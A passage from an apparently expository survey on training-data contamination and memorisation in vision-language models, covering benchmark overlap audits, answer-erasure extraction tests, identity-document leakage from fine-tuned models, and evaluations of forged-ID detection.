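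In pathology, researchers can often trace the overlap without comparing pictures at all. Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks*, studied scans of entire microscope slides. Most public training sets and tests in this field draw on The Cancer Genome Atlas, whose labels identify the institution, the patient and the slide. The team matched these labels and calculated the overlap in patients as

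ρ = (number of test patients who are also in training) / (number of test patients)

with a corresponding ratio for institutions. The training portion of one collection, WSI-Bench, included 92.3% of the patients in one widely used test and 100% of those in another. It even included 83.1% of the patients in its own test portion.

In another collection, WSI-VQA, no patient appears in both the training and test portions, but every test patient came from an institution that was also represented in training. Laboratories differ in how they stain and scan tissue, and these differences affect the embeddings. With an encoder called TITAN, slides from different institutions had an average similarity of 0.23, slides of different patients from the same institution about 0.74, and slides of the same patient about 0.90. If most of a hospital's slides showed one type of cancer, a model could use the colour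 of the stain as a clue to the diagnosis.

No slide or patient appears twice in WSI-VQA, so a search for copies would find no problem. Whether institutions shared between the training and test data invalidate the test depends on what the score is used for. A visual clue from a hospital's scanner would help with every new patient there but be useless at a hospital with a different scanner. Zhang and colleagues want to predict performance at new hospitals, so they count shared institutions as leakage. They also treat their rates as minimums, since their search misses slides that have lost their labels.

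### Whether overlap raises scores

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), the OpenAI paper that introduced CLIP, gave an early answer. It used a duplicate detector to divide each of 35 test sets into a part that overlapped with the training data and a clean part, then subtracted CLIP's accuracy on the clean part from its accuracy on the whole set. The difference is the amount by which overlapping images inflate the score. It equals *f*(*a* − *b*), where *f* is the fraction of the test set that overlaps, and *a* and *b* are CLIP's accuracy on the overlapping and clean parts.

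Nine test sets had no detected overlap with the training data. The median overlap was 2.2% and the mean was 3.2%. The overlap had little effect on scores, only seven of which shifted by more than 0.1 percentage points. Country211, which tests recognition of the country where a photograph was taken, had the largest overlap, 21.5%, but its score rose by only 0.2 percentage points.

In most of the test sets, so few pictures overlapped with the training data that a gap of several points between accuracy on the overlapping and clean parts would barely change the total. Country211 is better evidence because so many of its pictures overlapped. The gap there comes to less than one point, perhaps because captions seldom give a picture's location. According to the paper, its detector was imperfect and the overlapping and clean parts can differ in other ways. On Kinetics-700, for example, accuracy was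 apparently 20% lower on the overlapping part, which training on those pictures would not explain.

The recent audits report larger gaps, but the effect on the overall score depends just as much on the share of familiar images. The table's gap for Country211 and inflation for the pathology model are calculated from the published figures with the same formula.

| Model and test | Familiar share *f* | Gap *a* − *b*, in points | Inflation of the score, in points |
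|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP on Country211 | 21.5% | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| OpenCLIP on ImageNet, identical pictures | 0.5% | 6.0 | 0.03 |
| OpenCLIP on ImageNet, near-identical pictures | 4.6% | 14.1 | 0.6 |
| WSI-LLaVA on slides of two cancers | 85% | 3.8 | 3.2 |

The OpenCLIP results come from Ramos and colleagues, who also tested the model on matching photographs from Flickr30k with their captions. The model ranked the right caption first for 45.6% of the photographs with an identical copy in LAION and for 36.0% of those without one. For near-identical copies, the difference was about two percentage points, well within the variation between their repeated samples.

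Patients in the pathology test certainly overlap with those in the training data, but the effect on the model's score is uncertain. Zhang and colleagues compared familiar and new patients in four groups and found gaps of 3.4 to 7.5 points, all in the same direction. None of the gaps is large enough to rule out chance, and the largest is based on only 14 clean items, for which the standard error is about 13 points. The team treats the groups as independent, but the 14 and 44 clean items in two of them add up exactly to the 58 in a third, so the same items were probably counted more than once. Zhang and colleagues also call the size of the effect imprecise.

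For SLAKE-En, Xu, Wu and Ryu measured the probability each model assigned to the correct answers. Of four models, two assigned slightly higher probabilities on the flagged pictures and two slightly lower ones. BLIP-2, an older model with no known training on medical questions, showed a difference of similar size. These results are what one would expect if the matched images showed different patients. They do not measure the effect of true copies, because the audit found hardly any.

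To find out whether pictures with copies online are easier to classify, Mayilvahanan and colleagues retrained CLIP. They first confirmed the usual pattern on ImageNet-Sketch, a test made of drawings. CLIP correctly classified 35% of the drawings that had nothing similar in LAION, and up to 69% of those that had a duplicate there. They then took a training set of 201 million pictures, including ImageNet's own training pictures, and took out every picture that was more similar to a test drawing than anything in ImageNet was. This removed 8.3 million pictures, about 4% of the set.

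Accuracy on the drawings fell from 50.2% to 44.8%. On ImageNet-R, a test of paintings, toys and other renditions, the same procedure lowered accuracy from 72.9% to 69.5%. The similar pictures therefore helped, but much less than the gap between 35% and 69% suggests. Even without them, accuracy on the drawings was well above the roughly 14% expected from a model trained only on ImageNet with the same accuracy on ordinary photographs.

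The drop of 5.4 points probably overstates the effect of exact copies, since only 3.1% of the test drawings had a near-duplicate in LAION and the team also removed millions of pictures that merely looked similar. The experiment is less informative about ImageNet's own validation pictures, where accuracy barely changed, because the team left in place ImageNet's training portion, which contains near-duplicates of 2.67% of them.

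CLIP had to choose a category for each photograph in these tests, and contamination had only small effects on the results. This is weak evidence that contamination would also have small effects on questions whose answer is a name or number printed on the page. A model can learn what a dog looks like from thousands of other pictures, but the number on a sample passport appears only in copies of that passport and in text about it.

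## Reading a document or recalling its contents

*Extracting Training Data from Document-Based VQA Models* (Pinto, Rauschmayr et al., 2024) tests whether visual question answering (VQA) models read an answer or recall it, by erasing the answers from documents the models had trained on and asking the original questions again. The models still got some of the answers right.

### Erasing the answer

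The documents came from DocVQA. A model can answer every question in that benchmark by copying words from a scanned page, so the researchers knew what to erase. For a page *I* with question *Q* and answer *a*, the removal test works as follows:

1. Text-recognition software finds every place on the page where *a* is printed.
2. A white box covers each of these places. The result is the partial image *I*⁻ᵃ.
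3. The model *f* receives the partial image with the question from training.
4. The answer is extractable if *f*(*I*⁻ᵃ, *Q*) = *a*.

Some of the extractable answers were names, travel destinations and ticket numbers that occurred only once among roughly 40,000 training examples. The model may still have been trained on the same page more than once. *DocMIA* (Nguyen, Kerkouche and colleagues, 2025) points out that a document enters training again with each question about it.

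The test depends on erasing every copy of the answer from the page, and the software sometimes missed one. Pinto and colleagues therefore checked by hand a random sample of about 5,400 answers from about 1,200 pages. They discarded the cases where the answer was still visible or easy to work out, such as a missing value in a sequence of numbers, and kept 4,654. A passport would need the same care, because the machine-readable lines at the bottom of the page repeat the holder's name and passport number, run together with other characters.

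### The control model

A correct response does not prove memorisation, even if the answer was completely erased from the page, because the model may infer it from the rest of the page or from the question. For example, *How Robust is OCR-Reasoning?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 correctly answers about 17% of the questions in one test of text in images without receiving any image.

*Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem in text models. The researchers gave each model the words that came before an email address or phone number in its training data and checked whether it continued with the right one. The email addresses that the largest model reproduced overlapped with the prompt by 90% on average, compared with 50% for those it missed. Some of the phone numbers followed a fax number that differed by only a digit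 or two. When the researchers counted only cases with little overlap, the successes almost disappeared in all 32 languages they tested.

Pinto and colleagues dealt with this by training a control model. It had the same design as the first model and the same training data, except that they left out the 4,654 checked samples. If *E* is the set of answers that the first model can extract and *G* the set that the control can extract, the memorised answers are those in *E* but not in *G*:

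|*M*| = |*E* − *G*|

If the first model extracts 100 answers and the control extracts 40 of them, |*M*| is 60. The control read new documents as well as the first model did, so poorer reading did not explain its failures on the partial images. Jayaraman and colleagues made the same kind of comparison for objects in photographs.

The control model's training leaves out only the fine-tuning examples. If a page was also in the web data from an earlier stage of training, both models were trained on it, and any recall from that stage counts as ordinary ability. |*M*| may therefore be too low for models with large pre-training collections.

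A control for the sample passport would have to leave out every copy of the picture and every text that states the number. Wen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Cross-Modality Memorization in Vision-Language Models*, trained Gemma 3 to name 100 invented people from either pictures or written descriptions. The model could then also name people from the other form, though less accurately.

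### A memorisation score from 50 training runs

Two models can also give different answers because of chance events in training. For a firmer measure, Pinto and colleagues adapted a score from earlier work on memorisation, including *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021), which used it to set aside general knowledge that a model would have learned anyway. For sample *i*, the score is a difference between two probabilities:

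score(*i*) = P[*f*(*I*⁻ᵃ, *Q*) = *a*, if *i* was in training] − P[*f*(*I*⁻ᵃ, *Q*) = *a*, if *i* was left out]

They estimated these by training on 50 random subsets of the data, with each sample included in 25 of them.

Suppose a sample shows a delivery note and asks for the order number. With the number erased, 20 of the 25 models that trained on the note still give it, and so do 2 of the 25 that did not. The score is 20/25 − 2/25 = 0.72, with a standard error of about 0.10. If the question had asked for a page number, and 24 of the models that trained on the note and 23 of the others got it right, the score would be only 0.04, because models could usually answer without training on the note.

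A single pair of models would count the order number as memorised only if the first model gave it and the control did not, which has a probability of 0.80 × 0.92, or about 74%. A single pair can also wrongly count an answer as memorised. If every model gets an answer right half the time, the answer has a score of zero, but one pair in four would count it as memorised. *TRAP* (2026), a paper on text models, describes the difference between two such models as an unbiased but noisy estimate of the effect of a training example. The count |*E* − *G*| is biased because it ignores the answers that only the control gets right, which would offset the first model's lucky successes.

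In practice, luck seems to have had little effect. Most of the answers in *E* − *G* were ones that models almost never gave unless they had trained on the sample, while the answers in *G* had low scores. The count that needed less computing therefore consisted mostly of memorised answers. The saving was large, because one training run of the Donut model at full resolution occupied 64 processors for a day.

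The removal test addresses the second of the four premises behind a claim of contamination (that the model retained the material) but not the third (that the model uses the material). The original version of the score, which uses the complete page, comes closer to testing the third. Its average over the familiar items is the gap *a* − *b* in the formula for an inflated benchmark score, measured on the same items with and without training on them.

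### Why low resolution favours recall

Pinto and colleagues fine-tuned three models on DocVQA and then tested them. Two, Donut and Pix2Struct, are specialised document readers with 176 million to 1.3 billion parameters. The third, PaLI-3, is a general vision-language model with 5 billion parameters.

At the highest training resolution, about five million pixels per page, Donut had memorised 63 of the 4,654 answers, or 1.4%. As the resolution fell, the count rose to 109, then 168, and finally 756, or 16%. This is probably because training rewards correct answers whether the model reads them or recalls them. Learning to read sharp pages reduces errors on thousands of pages at once, but when the print is too blurred to read, the model can still reduce its errors by linking a particular page and question to the answer.

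In *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?*, Liang, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested DeepSeek-OCR, a model that compresses pages into few tokens, by replacing sensible words on the page with absurd ones of similar shape. Precision fell by about 11 points in the mode with the fewest image tokens, but by only 0.6 points in the most detailed mode they tested. This is further evidence that a model depends more on what it already knows when it sees less. It supports only that part of the explanation, because the model was filling gaps with its general knowledge of English, not with a remembered page.

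PaLI-3 had memorised the fewest answers, although it is the largest of the models and trained on much smaller images than Donut's sharpest version. At high resolution, its control could extract most of the same answers, which were often general knowledge, such as the meaning of an acronym or the properties of a chemical. Pinto and colleagues suggest that PaLI-3's web-scale pre-training reduced the need for memorisation. PaLI-3 also performed best on new documents, scoring 87.6 on the benchmark's measure, against 76.6 for the best Pix2Struct and 67.5 for the best Donut. The experiment cannot show that pre-training was the cause, because it compared only three kinds of model, which differ in many ways. Some of the pages may also have been in PaLI-3's web data, which would lower |*M*| for the reason given above.

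### What the models needed in order to recall

Pinto and colleagues then changed the question or the partial image to find out which cues mattered. When they erased all the text on the page, Donut's memorised answers fell from 63 to 26 and Pix2Struct's from about 94 to 27. Rewording the question also sharply reduced the number of memorised answers. Rotating or shifting the page had a smaller effect, and changing the brightness had a smaller effect still.

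When given the original question with a partial page from a different document, Donut still produced 4 of the original answers and Pix2Struct produced 21. Neither produced any when given the right page with an unrelated question, so the exact question was apparently the stronger cue. This gives some support to DatologyAI's view that a leaked question is more serious than a leaked picture. However, every sample in the experiment had entered training with its question, so the results do not show what a model retains from a passport page it was trained on with only a caption.

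### Training a model to abstain

Pinto and colleagues' most effective countermeasure was to add a second version of each training example, with the answer erased from the page and "ANSWER NOT PRESENT" as the correct response. They could then extract only 2 memorised answers from Donut and none from Pix2Struct or PaLI-3. Scores on new documents rose by 1.2 to 3.4 points. Rewording the user's question or attaching random characters to it worked less well, leaving 25 to 40 memorised answers in Donut and Pix2Struct and lowering the scores.

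The effect mostly carried over to pages without text, reworded questions and rotated scans, none of which were in the extra training. But a model that abstains has not necessarily forgotten anything. It may also learn to abstain because it sees a white box, rather than because the answer is missing. In *From Knowing to Abstaining*, He and Chen (2026) studied another benchmark, whose makers had blanked out table cells to create unanswerable questions. They could tell from the image alone, with over 99% accuracy, whether a question had an answer.

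Without such training, models seldom abstain. In a study by He and Chen, eleven recent models were asked questions that a photograph could not answer, with no hint that any might be unanswerable. The open models abstained in 11.4% of cases on average and the closed models in 16.3%. This helps the removal test, because retained information is more likely to show when a model always answers. Identity documents may be an exception. Wen and colleagues gave their invented people "favourite numbers" because most models refuse to supply information such as social security numbers. If a model declines to give the erased passport number, the evaluator cannot tell whether it has retained the number.

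### How far the rates apply to current models

Donut dates from 2022, and Pix2Struct and PaLI-3 from 2023. All three were fine-tuned on the same pages and questions used in the test. A current general-purpose model's training data might have included the sample passport among billions of other images, perhaps in a hundred copies and probably without the evaluator's question. The 1.4% and 16% figures are therefore not estimates for such a model.

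Current systems also differ widely in how faithfully they copy printed text. In *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, Lee, Ak and colleagues (2026) asked 15 systems to copy pages on which some words had their inner letters scrambled. Gemini 3 Flash never restored the original word, while Qwen3.5-4B did so for 27% of the scrambled words and olmOCR-2, a specialised document reader, for 59%. The systems were using their knowledge of spelling, not memory of a document, but the differences are large enough that a rate measured on one model does not reliably predict the rate on another.

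### Leakage from models trained on identity documents

The closest experiment to the passport case is in *Beyond Visual Evidence* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, August 2026). The team fine-tuned three models on computer-generated identity documents for invented people. The identity cards and passports came from the DocXPand-25k collection, and the driving licences came from IDNet. The team also made a noisy version of IDNet by shrinking some of the licences and placing them in the corner of a white canvas. They trained each model on 5,000 documents from one collection, for 15 passes over the data, to extract five fields, including the names and the document number.

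The team then asked for personal details when there was nothing to read. In one test, they used the same instruction with various images without text, such as faces cropped from the documents. In the other, they used a blank image with 1,300 different prompts. They counted an output as a leak if it matched at least two of three private fields (family name, given name and document number) for someone in the training data. The table shows the share of outputs with exact matches.

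| Model | Test | DocXPand-25k | IDNet | IDNet with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | Images without text | 83.5% | 0.4% | 34.6% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | Blank image, varied prompts | 64.4% | 0.0% | 16.0% |
| xGen-Phi3 | Images without text | 21.5% | 1.1% | 12.0% |
| xGen-Phi3 | Blank image, varied prompts | 1.7% | 8.2% | 8.6% |
| Idefics2 | Images without text | 18.9% | 0.1% | 30.0% |
| Idefics2 | Blank image, varied prompts | 0.0% | 1.5% | 4.1% |

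The two versions of IDNet provide the most informative comparison because their licences differ only in noise. On images without text, all three models leaked far more after training on the noisy version. Donut's results at low resolution showed the same pattern, in which models memorise more when some training pages are hard to read.

A leak can concern anyone in the training data, so a model that gave the same person's details for every picture would have a leak rate of 100% after memorising one record. LLaVA-1.5 came fairly close to this. Given 1,000 cropped faces, it leaked in 82.5% of cases but named only 55 different people. Given 1,000 unrelated photographs, it leaked in 95.5% of cases and named 32. The experiment therefore shows that the model had retained at least a few dozen of its 5,000 training records, but it does not show that the model had retained four-fifths of them.

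This also explains an apparent conflict with Pinto and colleagues, who extracted nothing when they replaced the page with a plain black or white image. They counted only the right answer for a particular document. Their test is more relevant to a benchmark, because a model that gives another person's number for the sample passport gets the item wrong.

The leak rate also depends on the threshold for a match. When Xu and colleagues accepted matches of 80% similarity, LLaVA-1.5's rate on the clean IDNet licences was 91.0% instead of 0.4%. Names and numbers in a common format can easily be that similar by accident. There was also no control model, so some exact matches on a common pair of names may be lucky guesses. Chance is a much weaker explanation for the results of a stricter count, which required both the given name and the document number to match exactly. By this count, LLaVA-1.5, trained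 on the cards and passports, still leaked in 64.2% of the tests with text-free images, with 62 different pairs of name and number. The leaks did not depend on a name in the prompt either. In the main test, this model leaked on 95.3% of the 300 prompts that named nobody.

To stop the leaks, Xu and colleagues trained the model further in repeated rounds. In each round, they used text-free images to find the pairs of name and number that the model was leaking. They then trained it to stop producing those pairs together from a blank image, while keeping its answers on ordinary documents close to those of the original model. Under the strict count, leakage fell from 64.2% to 0.1% with text-free images and from 65.9% to zero with varied prompts. The score for extracting fields from ordinary documents fell from 0.852 to 0.808. A cruder method, training the model away from the leaked details, also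 stopped the leaks but reduced that score to 0.119.

Using 500 images instead of 100 to look for leaks in each round upset the balance and lowered the extraction score to 0.306. The three models were no newer than 2024, and 15 passes over 5,000 documents is far more concentrated exposure than a page gets in web-scale training. The team measured leakage only when there was nothing to read, so retained details might still help a model read a blurred but visible document number.

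## Identity documents as test images

Ideally, an evaluator would test how well a model reads passports by photographing several hundred real ones, but few researchers can do this. Arlazarov, Bulatov and colleagues (2018) explain why in *MIDV-500*. People hesitate to lend their identity documents because whoever stores them might leak them. Each document also belongs to one person, so every addition requires another volunteer. Many countries prohibit even storing such data without a permit. Companies that check their customers' documents may have large collections, but they don't share them.

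Researchers use specimen documents, which are sample passports, licences and cards with invented personal details, published to show what the real ones look like. Only a few specimens exist for each type of document, and copyright protects most of them. Arlazarov and colleagues found 50 usable pictures on Wikimedia Commons, the media archive behind Wikipedia. They printed and laminated the pictures, then filmed each one ten times with two phones.

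The resulting dataset, MIDV-500, has 15,000 video frames, but they show only 50 documents, with 546 text fields in total. A model that had memorized those 546 short strings could give the printed details in any frame, however blurred. The team also published the original pictures and the correct text of every field, so the answers have been online since 2018. This had little effect on tests of the document-reading software of the time, which was not trained on billions of web pictures.

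Public datasets still contain few images of real identity documents. *From Forgeries to Foundation Models* (Das, Kumar C and Ramachandra, 2026), a survey of research on forged identity documents, compares nine public datasets or families of datasets. Only one contains material from real documents, and it consists of small patches cut from Spanish cards, which cannot be used to test whether a model can read a whole page.

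### Identity documents in CommonPool

Identity documents get into web-scale training data, as Hong and colleagues showed in their audit of CommonPool, a public collection of 12.8 billion web images with captions. In April 2025 they downloaded a random 0.1% of it, or 12.8 million entries. They used software to search the captions and the text in the pictures for personal identifiers, and it flagged possible government identifiers in about 4,100 captions and about 2,800 pictures. The researchers then inspected flagged pictures by eye, because the software often mistook random digits for identity numbers.

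In their inspection, Hong and colleagues found driver's licences, social security numbers, credit cards, passports from various countries, and birth certificates, mainly of celebrities. They give no count or confidence interval for any of these, but they did count résumés. Of 3,634 pictures that matched their search terms, 805 showed a legible résumé that was not obviously fake, and in 168 cases the team could confirm the online presence of the person described. They estimate with 95% confidence that the whole of CommonPool contains between 136,000 and 200,000 such résumés.

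By the same reasoning, if the sample contained two passports, the best estimate for the full collection would be 2,000, with a 95% interval from about 240 to 7,200. The true number could be higher still, because the search was mainly in English and missed documents that its keywords did not cover.

Hong and colleagues were concerned with the privacy of real people, so they excluded invented people from their résumé count. An evaluator, however, needs to know how many specimen documents CommonPool contains. A 0.1% sample could easily miss the one she plans to use. If CommonPool held 100 copies of her specimen passport, the probability that the sample included at least one would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 10%.

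Finding the passport in CommonPool would not show that a particular model had trained on it. By April 2025, 21.4% of the dataset's image links no longer worked, so a team that downloaded the images late might have received only the caption. Hong and colleagues note that a model will not necessarily reveal personal information that was in its training data. CommonPool's download program blurs faces by default, but this would leave a passport's name and number legible, so it is little help to an evaluator.

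Removing the original picture from the web may not keep it out of training data. Hong and colleagues traced one military document showing a social security number to a social media account in the name of the person on the document. CommonPool's copy came from a different site, so it would have remained available even if the account holder had deleted the original. Specimen documents are meant for the public, so other sites have more reason to copy them than private ones.

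### From public specimens to invented designs

Every identity document combines a template (the fixed design of its type) with field values (the name, dates and numbers filled in for one holder). In MIDV-500, both were public from the start. Later datasets replaced the field values first and then the templates.

For *MIDV-2020*, Bulatov, Emelianova and colleagues (2021) took ten of the 50 document types and created 100 new holders for each, with invented details, signatures and computer-generated faces. They printed all 1,000 documents, then photographed, scanned and filmed them. A model that answered with the name on the original specimen would be wrong, but it might still recognise the design, because the templates came from the same Wikimedia pictures. Nine of the ten types also appear in PRADO, the Council of the European Union's public online register of identity and travel documents.

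The new field values were unfamiliar only until Bulatov and colleagues published the 1,000 document images with the exact text of every field. A program that collects pictures from web pages would probably miss the images because they are inside archive files, but a developer who adds research datasets to the training data would include them.

*IDNet* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) also used templates from publicly available samples, including some that US motor vehicle departments had released. It covers 20 document types, ten from the United States and ten from the same European countries as MIDV-2020. Each type has 5,979 invented holders, and each holder's document comes with six altered versions for research on fraud detection, for a total of 837,060 images. The images are digital, not photographs of printed cards. The later *IDNet-2025 Dataset* is available on Hugging Face, a site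 where developers share models and training data.

IDNet's field values are less new than the number of holders suggests. A language model supplied the names, and for the Spanish cards the team asked it for 80 given names and 50 surnames. If a surname is partly illegible, a model trained on common Spanish surnames may be able to complete it from only a few letters. It could not complete a document number this way, because each number is random and unique within its country. The same 5,979 faces also appear on all 20 document types, so a model trained on the Greek passports would already have been trained on every face in the Finnish cards.

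*DocXPand-25k* (Lerouge, Betmont et al., 2024) replaced the templates too. A graphic designer created nine documents for fictional states: four identity cards, two residence permits and three passports. The team filled them with random details and generated faces, then inserted them into about 5,800 real photos, scans and screenshots, replacing the original documents. No model could have been trained on these designs before their release. But the documents follow the international standard for travel documents and use Western European languages, so a model trained on real passports can probably locate the document number.

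Training a model on a new template also makes that template a known one. Lerouge and colleagues trained three small classifiers on 18,153 of the images and tested them on others with the same templates but different backgrounds. All three identified the document type with over 99% accuracy. The fine-tuned models described in the previous section, which leaked holders' details, had learned those details from DocXPand-25k and IDNet.

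*FantasyID* (Korshunov, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2025) also uses invented templates, of which there are 13. The team printed 362 plastic cards and captured each with two phones and an office scanner. The faces belong to real people and come from research collections and from Flickr, a photo-sharing site. A model may therefore have seen the faces before, whereas MIDV-2020 put new faces on familiar designs. The names on the *FantasyID* cards are random, so recognising a face would not help a model give the right name. The designs are partly familiar too, since Idiap, the Swiss institute behind the dataset, describes them on its *FantasyID* page as inspired by authentic ones.

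| Dataset | New when it was released | What a model may already have known |
|---|---|---|
| MIDV-500 | Videos of the printed specimens | Templates, faces and all field values |
| MIDV-2020 | Field values, faces, photographs, scans and videos | Templates |
| IDNet | Combinations of field values | Templates, many of the names, possibly the faces |
| DocXPand-25k | Templates, field values, faces, composite images | The standard layout of travel documents |
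| FantasyID | Templates, field values, photographs and scans | Some of the faces, the general style of real cards |

### One passport in four versions

Suppose an invented country, Norland, published a specimen of its passport years ago, with Maria Muster as the holder and X0001234 as the document number. Last month, after the model's training had ended, Norland introduced a new design and kept Maria Muster as the sample holder. The passport office also lends the evaluator an unpublished specimen of each design with a different invented holder, Ilka Torven, so the evaluator now has four images.

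| | Known field values | New field values |
|---|---|---|
| **Known template** | Old design, Maria Muster, X0001234 | Old design, Ilka Torven, K7392046 |
| **New template** | New design, Maria Muster, X0001234 | New design, Ilka Torven, K7392046 |

Whether a model can recall an answer instead of reading it depends on the image and on the question.

A model asked to name the issuing country can identify Norland from the old design alone, even if the country's name is too blurred to read. On the new design, the name Maria Muster could also reveal the country. Only Ilka Torven's passport in the new design requires the model to read the country's name or infer the country from other details, such as the language.

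A model that recognises the old design gets a misleading score only if the evaluator wants to know how well it handles designs issued after its training.

When the task is to read the name, the field values matter more than the template. A model that has memorized the old specimen can answer "Maria Muster" without reading the print. The new design gives it fewer cues, but a legible document number might be enough for it to recall the name. Ilka Torven's passports are a fairer test. The one in the old design is particularly informative, because a model that answers "Maria Muster" is recalling the specimen instead of reading the name.

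**Checking the machine-readable zone.** One possible question is whether the machine-readable lines at the bottom of the page match the rest of it. They match on all four specimens, so a model that always answers "yes" would get full marks without reading the page or recalling it from training data. The test therefore needs some images in which they don't match. If Maria Muster's page were altered in this way, a model that relied on memory would probably miss the mismatch, and recall would lower its score.

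If the model has to copy out the machine-readable zone, it can recite Maria Muster's from memory. It could fill in part of Ilka Torven's from the name printed above, without recalling or reading the zone itself. The evaluator should therefore score separately the characters that do not appear elsewhere on the page.

Spotting a forged identity document depends partly on knowing the genuine design, for a model as for a border guard. This knowledge becomes a shortcut when the model rejects a document without examining it, because it recognises Maria Muster as the well-known sample holder. If the design is unfamiliar, the model has no genuine example for comparison and must look for physical traces of forgery or internal contradictions. A low score on new templates may therefore mean only that the model lacked a genuine example.

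Public datasets are weakest on this last task. Vinogradov (2026), in *Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?*, points out that these datasets imitate the design of identity documents but not the materials and printing methods. Korshunov and colleagues object that the makers of the MIDV datasets digitally removed the word "specimen" from the source pictures, so a program that looks for editing would find traces of it in documents labelled as genuine.

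Results on these datasets can be much better than results on real documents. In *IDTrust*, Al-Ghadi, Voerman and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier to distinguish original documents from scanned copies. On MIDV-2020, the basic version had an accuracy of 0.99 for all ten countries. On a private collection of genuine French documents, its accuracy was 0.96 to 0.99 for passports but only 0.50 to 0.61 for driving licences, where guessing would give 0.50.

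Copies may have been easier to identify in MIDV-2020 because the "originals" were clean digital template images, whereas the copies were scans of printouts of those templates. Any sign of paper or a scanner would have been enough to identify a copy. The French originals were frames from phone videos, so they differed from the copies in subtler ways. Familiarity with the templates is a less likely explanation, because the classifier had also trained on the French document types.

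### Three small models on private documents

In a presentation attack, someone shows the camera a false document. In *Multimodal Models Meet Presentation Attack Detection on ID Documents*, Villanueva, Espin and Tapia (2026) tested in March 2026 whether three open models could detect such attacks. The models were PaliGemma 2, LLaVA 1.6 and Qwen2.5, which have between 3 and 7 billion parameters. The test used 100 images of genuine documents and 100 attacks, from Spain and five Latin American countries. The attacks were paper prints, pictures on screens, plastic copies and tampered documents, with 25 of each.

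The team tried 25 prompts, and the wording often affected the verdict more than the image did. With most prompts, PaliGemma accepted 99% or 100% of the attacks as genuine. When the prompt described how fraudsters work, the model rejected nearly all the documents, including the genuine ones. A model that gives the same verdict on every image is not recognising templates or looking for signs of forgery.

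Such models also score how likely a document is to be genuine, and the tester can set the minimum score for acceptance. Raising this threshold stops more attacks but also rejects more genuine documents. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where the model accepts attacks at the same rate as it rejects genuine documents, and guessing gives 50%. LLaVA's best result was 25.0%, followed by PaliGemma's at 26.0% and Qwen's at 35.0%. These figures are somewhat optimistic because the researchers picked the best prompt using the same 200 images. With its best prompt and the standard threshold, LLaVA still accepted 88% of the attacks.

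In a separate trial with a single plastic forgery, all three models read the text without trouble but mostly failed to notice the material and print quality. The authors call this "physical blindness". Resolution may be part of the reason, since PaliGemma received images of 224 by 224 pixels, probably too coarse to show the texture of print on a card.

The documents came from a private collection, so the models are unlikely to have seen the holders' details in training, though they could have seen the templates. Spain's identity card, for example, is one of the ten document types in MIDV-2020. Because the collection is private, outsiders cannot repeat the test. Facephi, a company that develops identity verification, partly funded the work.

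### Nine models and 696 images

Das and colleagues ran a larger test for their survey. They produced 140 synthesised cards and photographed each with four devices, for a total of 560 attack images, then added 136 images of genuine documents. They tested four general-purpose models from OpenAI and Google, queried on 1 June 2026, and five more specialised systems. The test was zero-shot, meaning none of the models had trained on the evaluation images.

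| Model | Attacks accepted | Genuine documents rejected | Equal error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 37.1% | 5.9% | 13.8% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 37.1% | 0.0% | 14.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.3% | 17.6% | 17.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30.7% | 2.9% | 28.5% |
| DINOv2 | 27.1% | 38.2% | 29.4% |
| AS-DPAD | 27.9% | 32.4% | 32.3% |
| EdgeDoc | 30.7% | 76.5% | 47.1% |
| Sunlight | 25.0% | 61.8% | 50.7% |
| Two-Branch | 32.1% | 82.4% | 52.1% |

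The first two columns use the standard threshold. With a threshold strict enough to let through only 1% of the attacks, every model rejected more than 70% of the genuine documents. Das and colleagues conclude that none of them is reliable enough to check documents on its own. The four general models date from 2025, so the figures do not cover the newest systems.

The test is also smaller than its 696 images suggest because, as Das and colleagues acknowledge, four photographs of one card are not independent. All the acceptance rates for attacks are whole multiples of 1/140, and all the rejection rates for genuine documents are whole multiples of 1/34. One would expect this if the 136 genuine images showed 34 documents and all four pictures of a document always received the same verdict. GPT-5 Mini rejected no genuine documents, and the survey gives an upper limit of 2.7% for its true rejection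 rate, based on 136 images. With 34 independent documents, the limit would be about 10%.

One of the entries for GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini may also be a copying error. The two models have the same acceptance rate for attacks and the same average and spread of scores on the attack images, to three decimal places, although their scores on genuine documents differ. Such a close match is improbable for two different models.

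### Whether the templates were unseen

Das and colleagues say that all nine models faced "document templates not seen during training". Yet they based the attack cards on public reference layouts, including entries in PRADO and Indian identity documents, and replaced the text and the faces. The cards were new, but the models may well have seen the layouts in training, as in the Norland example, where Ilka Torven's details appear on the old passport design.

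Outsiders cannot determine whether the training data for GPT-5 and Gemini included the templates, because OpenAI and Google do not publish that data. PRADO, a public website, has pictures of identity documents, and Wikimedia Commons has specimens of some of the same types. Models trained on large parts of the web were very likely trained on some of these images. The researchers can vouch that they did not show the templates to the models, but they cannot rule out earlier exposure.

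The claim is uncertain even for some of the specialised systems. Das and colleagues fine-tuned DINOv2, AS-DPAD and Two-Branch partly on DLC-2021, a collection of videos of documents from MIDV-2020. Nine of the ten document types in MIDV-2020 are also in PRADO. If any of the attack cards copied one of those nine types, its template could have been in the fine-tuning data. The claim is more plausible for EdgeDoc, which was trained on FantasyID's invented designs.

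In much of this field, an "unseen" document type is one that was absent from the training portion of the dataset. IRISA, a French research institute, rearranged MIDV-2020 to test how well systems locate and read fields on such types. These types are new to a program that learns only from the training portion, but a vision-language model may already have been trained on images of them from Wikimedia Commons, however the dataset is arranged.

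The nine models made too many errors to be reliable, whether or not the templates were new to them. The test cannot establish how well they would handle an unfamiliar design. If knowing the genuine layout helps a model notice mistakes in a copy, the model would do worse on new templates than its results in the table. But a model might also accept a forgery because the layout looks right, and familiarity would then have added to the errors. Separating the two effects would require forgeries of equal quality based on designs first published after the models' training had ended.

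## Knowing the subject of a picture without looking closely

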